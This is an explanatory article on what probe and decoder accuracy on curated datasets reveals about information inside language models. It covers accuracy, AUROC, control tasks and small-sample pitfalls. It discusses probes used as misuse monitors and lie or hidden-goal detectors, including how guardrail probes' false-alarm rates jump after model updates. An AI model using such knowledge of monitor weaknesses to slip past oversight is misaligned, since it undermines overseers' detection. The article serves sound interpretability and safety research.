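# What the accuracy of probes and decoders on curated datasets shows about information inside AI models

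## What are probes and decoders, and what claims are built on their accuracy?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal numbers as input and predicts some property of what the network is processing, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether a statement is true, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network contains. Companies have also begun to use them to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now used to screen for misuse in public versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive for this purpose because the network computes its internal numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

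Those internal numbers are called activations. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A series of layers then rewrites these vectors, each layer mixing in information from earlier tokens. One input therefore produces a vector for every token position at every layer. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a review of 50 tokens produces 1,600 vectors, or about 6.5 million numbers, which is too many for anyone to read by eye.

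Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a general tool. Working with image networks, they attached a linear classifier to each layer and trained it to name the object in the picture while the network stayed fixed. A linear classifier predicts from a weighted sum of the layer's numbers. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many different spots. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured, almost never rising between layers. Work on language began at about the same time, and most probing today concerns language models.

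### A probing experiment, step by step

For example, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, trained probes to detect sentiment in film reviews. They used three public collections of reviews labeled positive or negative, and from the largest, IMDB, they kept 7,000 reviews for training and 7,000 for testing. They ran every review through a Llama model (the target model) and stored the activations. The model produces a vector for each token, but the probe needs one input per review, so they used the last token's vector, the average over all tokens, or one of four other ways of pooling. They then fitted classifiers to the training vectors at each layer and measured how often each classifier labeled the held-out test reviews correctly. The best simple probes reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers of all three Llama models.

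Test reviews from the same collection as the training reviews are in-distribution data. Reviews from elsewhere, or text that is not a review, are out-of-distribution. A score on one kind of data is, by itself, only weak evidence of the score on the other.

The choice of layer and token position can change what a probe detects. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and used the vectors at the final full stop. When the vectors came from the last word instead, the largest differences among them sometimes reflected that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Trying many options can also inflate the reported accuracy. A researcher who tests six kinds of pooling at each of 32 layers has 192 scores to choose from, and the best will be slightly inflated by chance unless the researcher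 makes the choice on separate data.

### Two ways to fit a linear probe

The commonest linear probe is logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector and y is the label, 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. The function σ maps w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. For instance, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) minimises the average of −log p(correct label) plus α‖w‖², where α sets the strength of the penalty.

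The difference-of-means probe needs no search. Average the vectors of the positive reviews to get μ⁺, average those of the negative reviews to get μ⁻, and take

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

as the direction. The score of a new review is θ·h, and a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that two positive reviews gave (4, 2) and (0, −2) while two negative ones gave (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The averages are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so their difference is θ = (2, 0). The positive reviews score 8 and 0, the negative ones score 4 and −4, and the halfway threshold is 2, so this probe classifies two reviews correctly and two incorrectly. Logistic regression with a light penalty settles near w = (2, −2) and b = −2. It classifies all four correctly, because w·h + b is 2 for both positive reviews and −2 for both negative ones,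 giving probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that a review is positive.

In this example, the difference of means recovers the sentiment direction exactly, while logistic regression tilts away from it and gets a better score. A positive opinion adds 2 to the first number and nothing to the second, while some other feature, say the formality of the prose, pushes both numbers up or down together. The tilt improves the score by cancelling the effect of formality. Marks and Tegmark use a case of this shape to argue for difference-of-means probes. On their own data, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the difference-of-means directions had more influence on the model's output when they intervened on them. The two methods can also find nearly the same direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, measured a cosine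 similarity of 99% between the two directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

### Decoders that answer in words

A linear probe gives one number in answer to one fixed question. A text decoder is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them in words. For example, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes giving a decoder vectors from a film review and asking, "Is this a positive sentiment?" Researchers can score yes-or-no answers just as they would score a probe. Other decoders write free descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) presents one that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and warns that its descriptions are sometimes wrong and include invented details. Fluent descriptions are more persuasive than a probe's number and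 need at least as much checking.

### Accuracy, base rate and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. It means little without the base rate, the share of items that really are positive. If 2% of a model's answers are lies, a detector that labels every answer honest is 98% accurate. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which probes predict whether a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. In the settings where only 13% to 29% of cases were "ready", even the best possible threshold beat always answering "not ready" by less than three percentage points. The probes had still picked up some signal, but it was hardly visible in their accuracy.

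The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) shows this. The curve plots the rate of hits against the rate of false alarms at every threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the two-dimensional example above, the difference-of-means probe had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.75, because it ranked three of the four positive–negative pairs correctly. The video probes had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.76 in those settings.

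Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it does not change when every score moves by the same amount. Accuracy can collapse. Here are ten reviews, five of each kind, and a probe that calls a review positive when its score is above 0:

| | Scores of negative reviews | Scores of positive reviews | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0.7 | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 90% | 0.96 |
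| Every score 5 higher | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.7 | 5.5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 50% | 0.96 |

In the second row the probe calls everything positive. Moving the threshold from 0 to 5 brings the 90% back.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probes or their thresholds. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without new labels.

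A fall in accuracy on new data may mean that the probe's direction no longer tracks the property, or only that the threshold is now in the wrong place. AUROC is therefore the better guide to whether the information can be recovered. But it can badly mislead if the probe will be used as an alarm, because the error rates at the actual threshold then matter more.

### Why the datasets are curated

Sentiment is easy to study because film reviews come with star ratings. Most properties that matter for safety don't come with labels. Nobody has a ready collection of a model's lies, labeled as lies, and real cases of a model hiding a goal are rare and hard to confirm. Researchers therefore choose or write a limited set of inputs for which they know the answer, called a curated dataset.

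The other reason to curate a dataset is control. Marks and Tegmark wanted to know how a model represents truth, and their results would have been harder to interpret if the model did not know the facts, so they used simple, uncontroversial statements. Each of their curated datasets had one topic and one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." Tigges and colleagues did much the same for sentiment. They used a made-up review, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it," and varied only the adjective and the verb, drawing from 85 adjectives and 8 verbs.

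Such a design fixes the topic, the wording, the format and the source of the text. That makes the comparison clean, and it also limits what a score on the dataset can mean. In the made-up reviews the adjective and the verb always agree, nobody writes "not incredible", and nobody is sarcastic. A probe for the reviewer's opinion and a probe for pleasant words would get the same score, and no number of further reviews from that template would separate them. (Tigges and colleagues knew this, and went on to test negated phrases and real reviews.)

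### Four claims that one score may have to support

Suppose that a sentiment probe labels 90% of held-out film reviews correctly. That score might be used to support four different claims: that sentiment is recoverable on this dataset, that it is recoverable on other kinds of data, that the probe recovers sentiment itself and not just its correlates, and that the model uses this information. Belinkov's 2022 critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, found that researchers had taken good scores as evidence of a representation's "quality", of the "readability" or "extractability" of information, and sometimes of how the model does its task, often without defining these terms.

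The score is most directly evidence of recoverability on this dataset, meaning that a classifier of this type, given these activations, can predict the labels of reviews like these. Even for this claim, the score needs a comparison. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, and the answer depends on what the same probe achieves on an untrained network or with random labels, or what a good classifier achieves from the text alone. The probe may also do some of the computation itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that recover the correct answer to a sum more than 90% of the time, even where the model gets it wrong, and takes this to suggest that the model encodes the correct answer. The paper then raises the concern that the probe might be picking up the two numbers and learning to do the sum itself.

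Recoverability on other data means that a probe also works on text unlike the dataset it was trained on. For a sentiment probe, this could include restaurant reviews, angry letters, or backhanded praise. Belinkov notes that a dataset is only a stand-in for the task and that the effect of choosing one dataset over another had received little study. Probes sometimes do work on other data. Tigges and colleagues used logistic regression to fit a direction to the adjectives in made-up reviews, then applied it to ordinary web text. For the tokens with the most extreme scores, the direction's classifications matched GPT-4's judgments of the tokens in context 89% of the time. However, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

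Even a probe that transfers well may measure sentiment mixed with something else. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two scores, T and T + 0.5N. T is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and N is 1 if the reviewer writes in the first person and 0 otherwise. The mixed score gives positive reviews 1 or 1.5 and negative reviews 0 or 0.5, so both scores rank every positive review above every negative one and have an AUROC of 1. But changing "Great plot" to "I loved the plot" raises the mixed score by 0.5, even though the opinion is the same. Klein then produced this effect in real probes by training them on Amazon reviews selected so that first-person wording matched the label 90% of the time. Among the probes for one model whose AUROC was statistically indistinguishable from the best, adding or removing a first-person reference moved the score by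 11% to 22% of the distance between the average positive and average negative review.

The claim that the model uses the information is of a different sort, because it concerns the model's own computation. Researchers fit a probe after the model has finished training, and the fitting does not involve what the model does next with its activations. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, classes decodability as a correlational finding, coarser than a causal one. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

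These claims run from modest to ambitious, but establishing a later one does not automatically establish the earlier ones. Tigges and colleagues swapped activations between positive and negative reviews along a direction found by logistic regression. This reversed the model's preferred answer in 86% of the made-up reviews but only 17% of the real ones. Evidence that a model uses a direction is therefore also specific to the data tested.

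## Does high accuracy show that the information is in the activations?

In the strict sense of "information", yes, but the claim is weaker than it sounds. Information theory measures information in bits, as a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about a label Y is its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of items with label y. If half of a set of film reviews are positive, H(Y) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If 90% are positive, it is only 0.47 bits, because "positive" is usually the right guess. Now let H(Y|h) be the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the activation vector h. The mutual information between activations and label is the difference:

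I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|h)

For a balanced label with two values, the mutual information between the activations and the label ranges from 0 bits, when the activations give no information about the label, to 1 bit, when they determine it.

A probe's accuracy puts a floor under this quantity. Suppose a probe labels 90% of a balanced set of reviews correctly. Anyone who has its answer lacks only one thing, which is whether this answer is among the 10% that are wrong. The uncertainty about that is at most

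H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The probe computes its answer from the activations, so someone with the activations can be no more uncertain about the label than someone with the answer alone. The mutual information between the activations and the label is therefore at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It may be higher, since another probe might predict the label more accurately.

The floor also depends on the base rate. For the detector that labels every answer honest when 2% are lies, H(Y) is 0.14 bits and the uncertainty about its errors is also 0.14 bits, so the floor is zero. The floor applies only to the distribution that supplied the test data, and a small test set estimates it with some error. For example, a vector that recorded only the adjective would hold a full bit about the opinion in the made-up reviews of Tigges and colleagues, but perhaps none in sarcastic reviews.

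### The text already holds the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, followed the strict definition to an awkward conclusion. A model computes its activations from the text X by a fixed procedure, and the data processing inequality states that no computation on X can add information about Y:

I(h; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Anyone who has the text could run the model to get the activations, so the activations cannot provide more information than the text does. If different texts never produce the same activations, the activations also identify the text, so both provide the same amount of information.

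Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT, the language model they studied, produces different activations for different sentences. If so, its activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a researcher can know this before training a probe. They concluded that researchers estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and that it makes no difference whether the probe "found" the information or "learned the task".

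Their assumption has now been proved for decoder-only transformers, the design that most current language models use. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that these models are injective, meaning that different prompts give different vectors at the last token. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, random starting weights, a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes below 1, and a network made entirely of "real-analytic" functions, which are smooth in a strong sense.

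In rough outline, the argument starts from the squared distance between any two different prompts' final vectors, which is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. This one is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different final vectors. Random starting weights therefore do so with probability 1. Training does not change this, because gradient steps cannot map a region with volume into a set with none.

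One can still build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two words the same input vector. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for accidental ones in trained models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. For GPT-2 small and Gemma 3 1B, they then took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. That gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. (They also rebuilt prompts exactly from stored activations.)

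The assumptions do not quite fit real training, because the mathematics does not cover low-precision arithmetic or the clipping of weights or gradients (von Strauss, 2025, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*). In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number with 4 bits. For practical purposes, then, the last token's activations determine everything that the prompt determines.

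This makes "the information is in the activations" true of almost everything. The proof covers random starting weights, so an untrained model holds as much information about a review's sentiment as a trained one. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a scheme that assigns every sentence its own serial number, which would also hold as much. Mutual information also cannot separate what is hidden in the model from what is in its input. With the weights fixed, everything in the activations is a function of the text, so a hidden goal that showed only in the activations would still count as information in the text.

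The more interesting question is how easily someone can extract the information, and with what kind of classifier. Pimentel and colleagues came to the same view, partly because of their own experiments. They trained deep probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations hold at least as much information as fastText's vectors. But in six of the languages the estimate for BERT was lower, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, because probes with limited training data failed to extract all the information. Belinkov's review also recommends asking how hard a property is to extract, not just whether it is present.

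### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted messages hold all the information about the enemy's plans that the originals do. Nobody without the key can use it. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader may use:

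H_V(Y|h) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(Y|h) over predictors f in V

I_V(h→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h)

Here f(Y|h) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the true label given h, and H_V(Y) is the same minimum for predictors that are not given h. I_V is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it measures the information a linear probe can use if V contains only linear classifiers. Logistic regression minimises this same average (apart from any penalty on the weights), so probing with logistic regression estimates usable information.

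The estimate depends on the probe's confidence as well as its accuracy. A probe that is right on 90% of a balanced test set and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. If another probe with the same accuracy always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, its confident mistakes raise the average loss to 0.68 bits, and the estimate falls to 0.32 bits.

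Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Decryption creates it, and so do the layers of a language model. We can therefore say that Llama's middle layers "contain" sentiment, meaning that the model has processed the text enough for a weighted sum of the activations to recover it. Such a claim is always relative to particular conditions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose that it should name the model, the layer, the property and the data distribution, and state how much error it tolerates.

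*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the amount of training data rather than the set of predictors, and measures how much information someone new to the task could extract after seeing a given dataset. The two limits interact. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating I_V shrinks as the sample grows, but their bound is looser for richer sets of predictors. Results from a powerful probe on a small dataset are therefore hard to interpret, which is one reason to use control tasks, which have arbitrary labels.

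### What the activations add to the words

Much of a review's sentiment is clear from its words. To find out what the model's processing adds, researchers often train one probe on the activations h and another on a baseline B, then subtract the second score from the first. The baseline can be, for example, the word embeddings, which are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before it processes context.

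Hewitt and colleagues found a flaw in this subtraction. Activations could record the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Because most words are not ambiguous, a probe on these activations would do worse than one on the word embeddings, and the subtraction would give a negative number even though the activations hold exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

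Their remedy, conditional probing, gives both probes the baseline:

score of a probe on [B; h] − score of a probe on [B; 0]

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros replace the missing activations. The difference estimates I_V(h→Y | B), the usable information that h adds when B is already available.

This can change conclusions about where a model keeps information. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the ordinary subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part that depends on context persists much deeper, and that the decay is in the part already available from the word itself. In ELMo, an older model with two contextual layers, the ordinary method gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. For sentiment, the two methods gave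 nearly the same results in both models.

### Why a low score does not show absence

Suppose activations consist of two independent numbers, s and t, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A linear probe can read either one perfectly. Let the label be their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when s and t differ and 0 when they are the same.

| s | t | XOR | Best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
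| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

No linear classifier gets all four rows right. It would have to give positive scores to the two middle rows and negative scores to the first and last. But the middle rows add up to (1, 1), and so do the first and last, so the two pairs of scores must have the same sum, which cannot be both positive and negative. A linear classifier can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy, even though s and t completely determine the label and share 1 bit of mutual information with it. The usable information for logistic regression is 0 bits, because the average loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, and the probe then gives every row a probability of 0.5. If a later layer also computes the product st, the label equals the weighted sum s + t − 2st, and a linear probe gets every row right.

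*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a similar case, a small language model trained on lists of moves from Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Linear probes for the colour of the disc on each square did poorly, with error rates above 20%, while two-layer nonlinear probes got as low as 1.7%, according to the summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The model appeared to store the board nonlinearly. Then *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Colour is the XOR of that fact and whose turn it is. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes reached about 75% on black against white and up to 99.5% on "mine" against "yours". (The first figure may be so close to the theoretical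 75% partly by luck, since the probes also had to deal with empty squares.) The linear probes for colour did poorly because of the researchers' choice of label. They would have done well on a dataset containing only positions where black is to move, because "black" and "mine" are the same thing in those positions.

Language models sometimes make an XOR linearly readable. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online discussion, participants disagree about why probes on Llama-2-13B could read XORs that had no obvious use. In one participant's preliminary replication on another model, probes got over 90% accuracy on each of two features but no more than 75% on their XOR. So we can't assume in advance that an XOR will or won't be linearly readable.

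A nonlinear probe can fail as well. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares 72 combinations of model and task. In five of them, only a two-layer probe could recover the answer from the activations. In another five, none of the three decoders could, even though adding a suitable vector to the activations still made the model perform the task. A low score shows that one kind of probe, trained on a given amount of data, did not find the property as it was labeled, which is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

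### Do later layers read activations linearly?

A good reply is that if the model reads its activations mostly through linear maps, then a linear probe measures roughly what the model can use, and information that only a complicated classifier can find matters less. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue along these lines in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. The part of an attention head that copies content between positions is linear, and so is the final step that turns a vector into scores for the next token. They prove that any feature such a map reads out must lie in the same set of directions in every context.

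They also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the linear final step with a nonlinear output network. The output network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. From some random starting points, the model found a solution with a simple circular structure, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. A linear output seems to push models towards linear representations, which a nonlinear output doesn't require.

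This is a decent reason to start with linear probes, but it does not make them the right test everywhere. The theorem assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, so it cannot establish that this is true of deception, for example. Each transformer layer also contains a small nonlinear network, which can easily compute an XOR. Lee and colleagues note that the main proofs of linear structure cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, a mismatch nobody has yet explained.

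A more careful approach is to give the probe the same form as the model component that would read the information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, built a probe with the form of an attention head and trained it to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences from BERT. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about that structure, while a more restricted probe, modelled on earlier work, extracted only 23. The attention probe did far worse on an untrained model with the same architecture, although the mutual information between activations and grammatical structure would be the same for both models. BERT's own attention heads could have extracted the structure, but none produced patterns that closely resembled it, and whether they do extract it remained an open question.

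## Could the score come from the probe or the small sample?

Yes, either one can produce a high score without the other. A probe is itself a trained model. The activations nearly always determine the whole input, so a flexible probe with enough examples can learn to compute a label from them, even if the target model never computed that label itself. A probe with thousands of weights and few examples can also fit meaningless labels.

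### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, started from part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. They then drew a random tag for every distinct word and gave it to each occurrence of that word, so that "dog" might be an adverb throughout. This is a control task. Grammar is no help with it, and the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

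selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their probes took activations from the first contextual layer of ELMo and were trained on about 40,000 sentences. Some were linear, and others had a hidden layer of nonlinear units.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
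| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because the same probe gets 92.8% on tags that ELMo cannot have learned. The gap between these two accuracies, called selectivity, is 4.5 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain such probes, lowered selectivity slightly, to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity considerably and barely reduced accuracy.

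Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and that probes use it as a shortcut.

A high control score shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe, which got 74.48% on random tags. That would make it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. I think this objection is fair, because the activations carry word identity and selectivity partly measures how easy that is to read.

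Belinkov also points out that random tags are harder to use as a control for sentences. Words recur, so each word can be given its own random tag, but every film review is different. A control for sentences can instead use something else that recurs, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B, so they had picked up more than position.

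### Counting the probe's effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the length of a message. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have a probe that assigns probability p(yᵢ|hᵢ) to each correct label, sending the labels takes −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|hᵢ) bits. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

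The variational code charges for the probe directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that both sides agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E_β is an average over weights drawn from β. The KL term is the number of bits needed to get from α to β. It is small if the probe works with few weights or imprecise ones.

The online code avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses the probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Alice has sent every label.

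Suppose a probe is trained on two tasks, each with 100 balanced yes-or-no labels, and ends up at 0.47 bits per label on both. On the first task it reaches that level after 10 examples, so the message takes 10 + 90 × 0.47 ≈ 52 bits. On the second it does no better than chance until it has seen 50 examples, so the message takes 50 + 50 × 0.47 ≈ 74 bits. The second message is longer because the regularity was harder to find, even though the final accuracy is the same.

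A probe with two hidden layers, trained on ELMo's context-free word vectors, predicted random tags more accurately than real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). The variational code was still much longer for the random tags (267 kilobits against 163). Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Ranking the tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the designs, while ranking them by code length gave the right order for all ten.

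Description length thus removes much of the need to tune the probe until it is selective. But it does not identify what the probe has learned, because a surface cue, such as a word that appears only in positive reviews, may be easy to learn and so give a short code.

### Random encoders and repeated test items

Another baseline is the same network with random weights. An untrained network still passes on the text in scrambled form, so its score shows what a probe can achieve without any learned processing. This score is often surprisingly high. When Voita and Titov randomised the layers above ELMo's word vectors, a probe identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained model. The code lengths differed more, at 273 kilobits for the randomised model and 209 for the trained one.

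In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) traced much of this success to the test data. In edge probing, a probe receives the activations for one or two words or phrases and predicts a property such as grammatical role. They examined 17 datasets and counted the test items that a lookup table could solve, because the same word or phrase had appeared in training with only one label. The share was 97% in a standard part-of-speech dataset, 71% in a dataset of named entities, and 3% in a dataset of relations between nouns.

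After they removed these items, a linear probe for part-of-speech tags on web text scored 79.7% with BERT and 25.9% with a randomly initialised BERT. The percentage drops they report imply scores of about 94% and 63% before the removal, so the gap grew from 31 points to 54. Scores dropped more for random encoders than for trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets.

Filtering did not help in every test. On a dataset of difficult pronouns, the linear probe scored 48.4% with trained BERT and 49.7% with random BERT, so this result is no evidence that BERT learned anything in training.

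Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that description-length probes may be unnecessary on large datasets once repeated items are removed, though they say they are not criticizing the method in general. Filtering has the advantage of revealing the shortcut, but a researcher has to think of the shortcut first. Description length can signal a problem even when the researcher hasn't.

### Why a perfect fit to the training data means nothing

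Most datasets on lying or hidden goals are far smaller than those for grammar, and here even a linear probe is too flexible. Take n activation vectors of d numbers each, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. A linear probe fits them all if

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i.

Fitting a linear probe exactly to n labelled examples, each with d activation values, means solving n equations with d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning that none lies in the flat space through the others, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. Llama has 4,096 activation values, so a hyperplane can separate as many as 4,097 points in general position by label, even if the labels were assigned by coin flips, and training accuracy on a few hundred examples is therefore not evidence about the model.

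*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) has this problem, with 100 prompts and 8,192 activation values. The prompts asked Llama 3.3 70B for things that mildly conflicted with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model sidestepped 42 of them, for example by asking a clarifying question, and answered the rest. The probe had to predict whether the model would sidestep or answer, using activations at the last token of the prompt.

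Jalal-Kamali used five-fold cross-validation, training a probe on four fifths of the data and testing it on the remaining fifth, with each fifth used once as the test set. He chose the penalty on large weights by a second round of cross-validation within the training data. The best layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. He then reran the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. From layer 16 onwards, the real score was higher than every score from shuffled labels, which gives p ≈ 1/201, or 0.005.

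In a further control, the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller Llama model that had not written any of the responses. Much of the signal was therefore in the prompts, some of which were more ambiguous than others. Jalal-Kamali notes that part of the remaining 14 points may also come from the larger model processing the prompts in more detail.

Small samples also leave the probe's direction uncertain. Jalal-Kamali fitted directions to each half of the prompts separately. The two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, but the two from a regularised regression had a similarity of only 0.29. Both methods separated the test prompts about equally well, so a good held-out score is weak evidence for a claim about one particular direction.

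### How uncertain is a score on 50 items?

If a probe labels 45 of 50 test items correctly, its measured accuracy is p = 0.9. The Wilson interval gives a range for its true accuracy:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a probe classifies 45 out of 50 examples correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 79% to 96%. With 450 correct out of 500, it is about 87% to 92%. Many differences in accuracy between layers or methods on small curated datasets are smaller than the 17-point width of the first interval.

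The interval also omits variation from training the probe, since a different training sample would have produced a different probe. In simulations in *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a test that resampled the items but kept the fitted probe raised a false alarm up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe.

### Picking the best layer

Suppose a model has 32 layers, none with information about the label. On 50 balanced test items, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of √(0.25/50), or about 7 points. The best of 32 independent draws is on average about two standard deviations above the mean of 50%, so the best layer would score about 65%.

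Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the output of the one before, so the actual inflation is smaller. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the labels for probes that predict whether a model's medical answers are correct. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one setting. With real labels, the probes scored 0.71 to 0.77.

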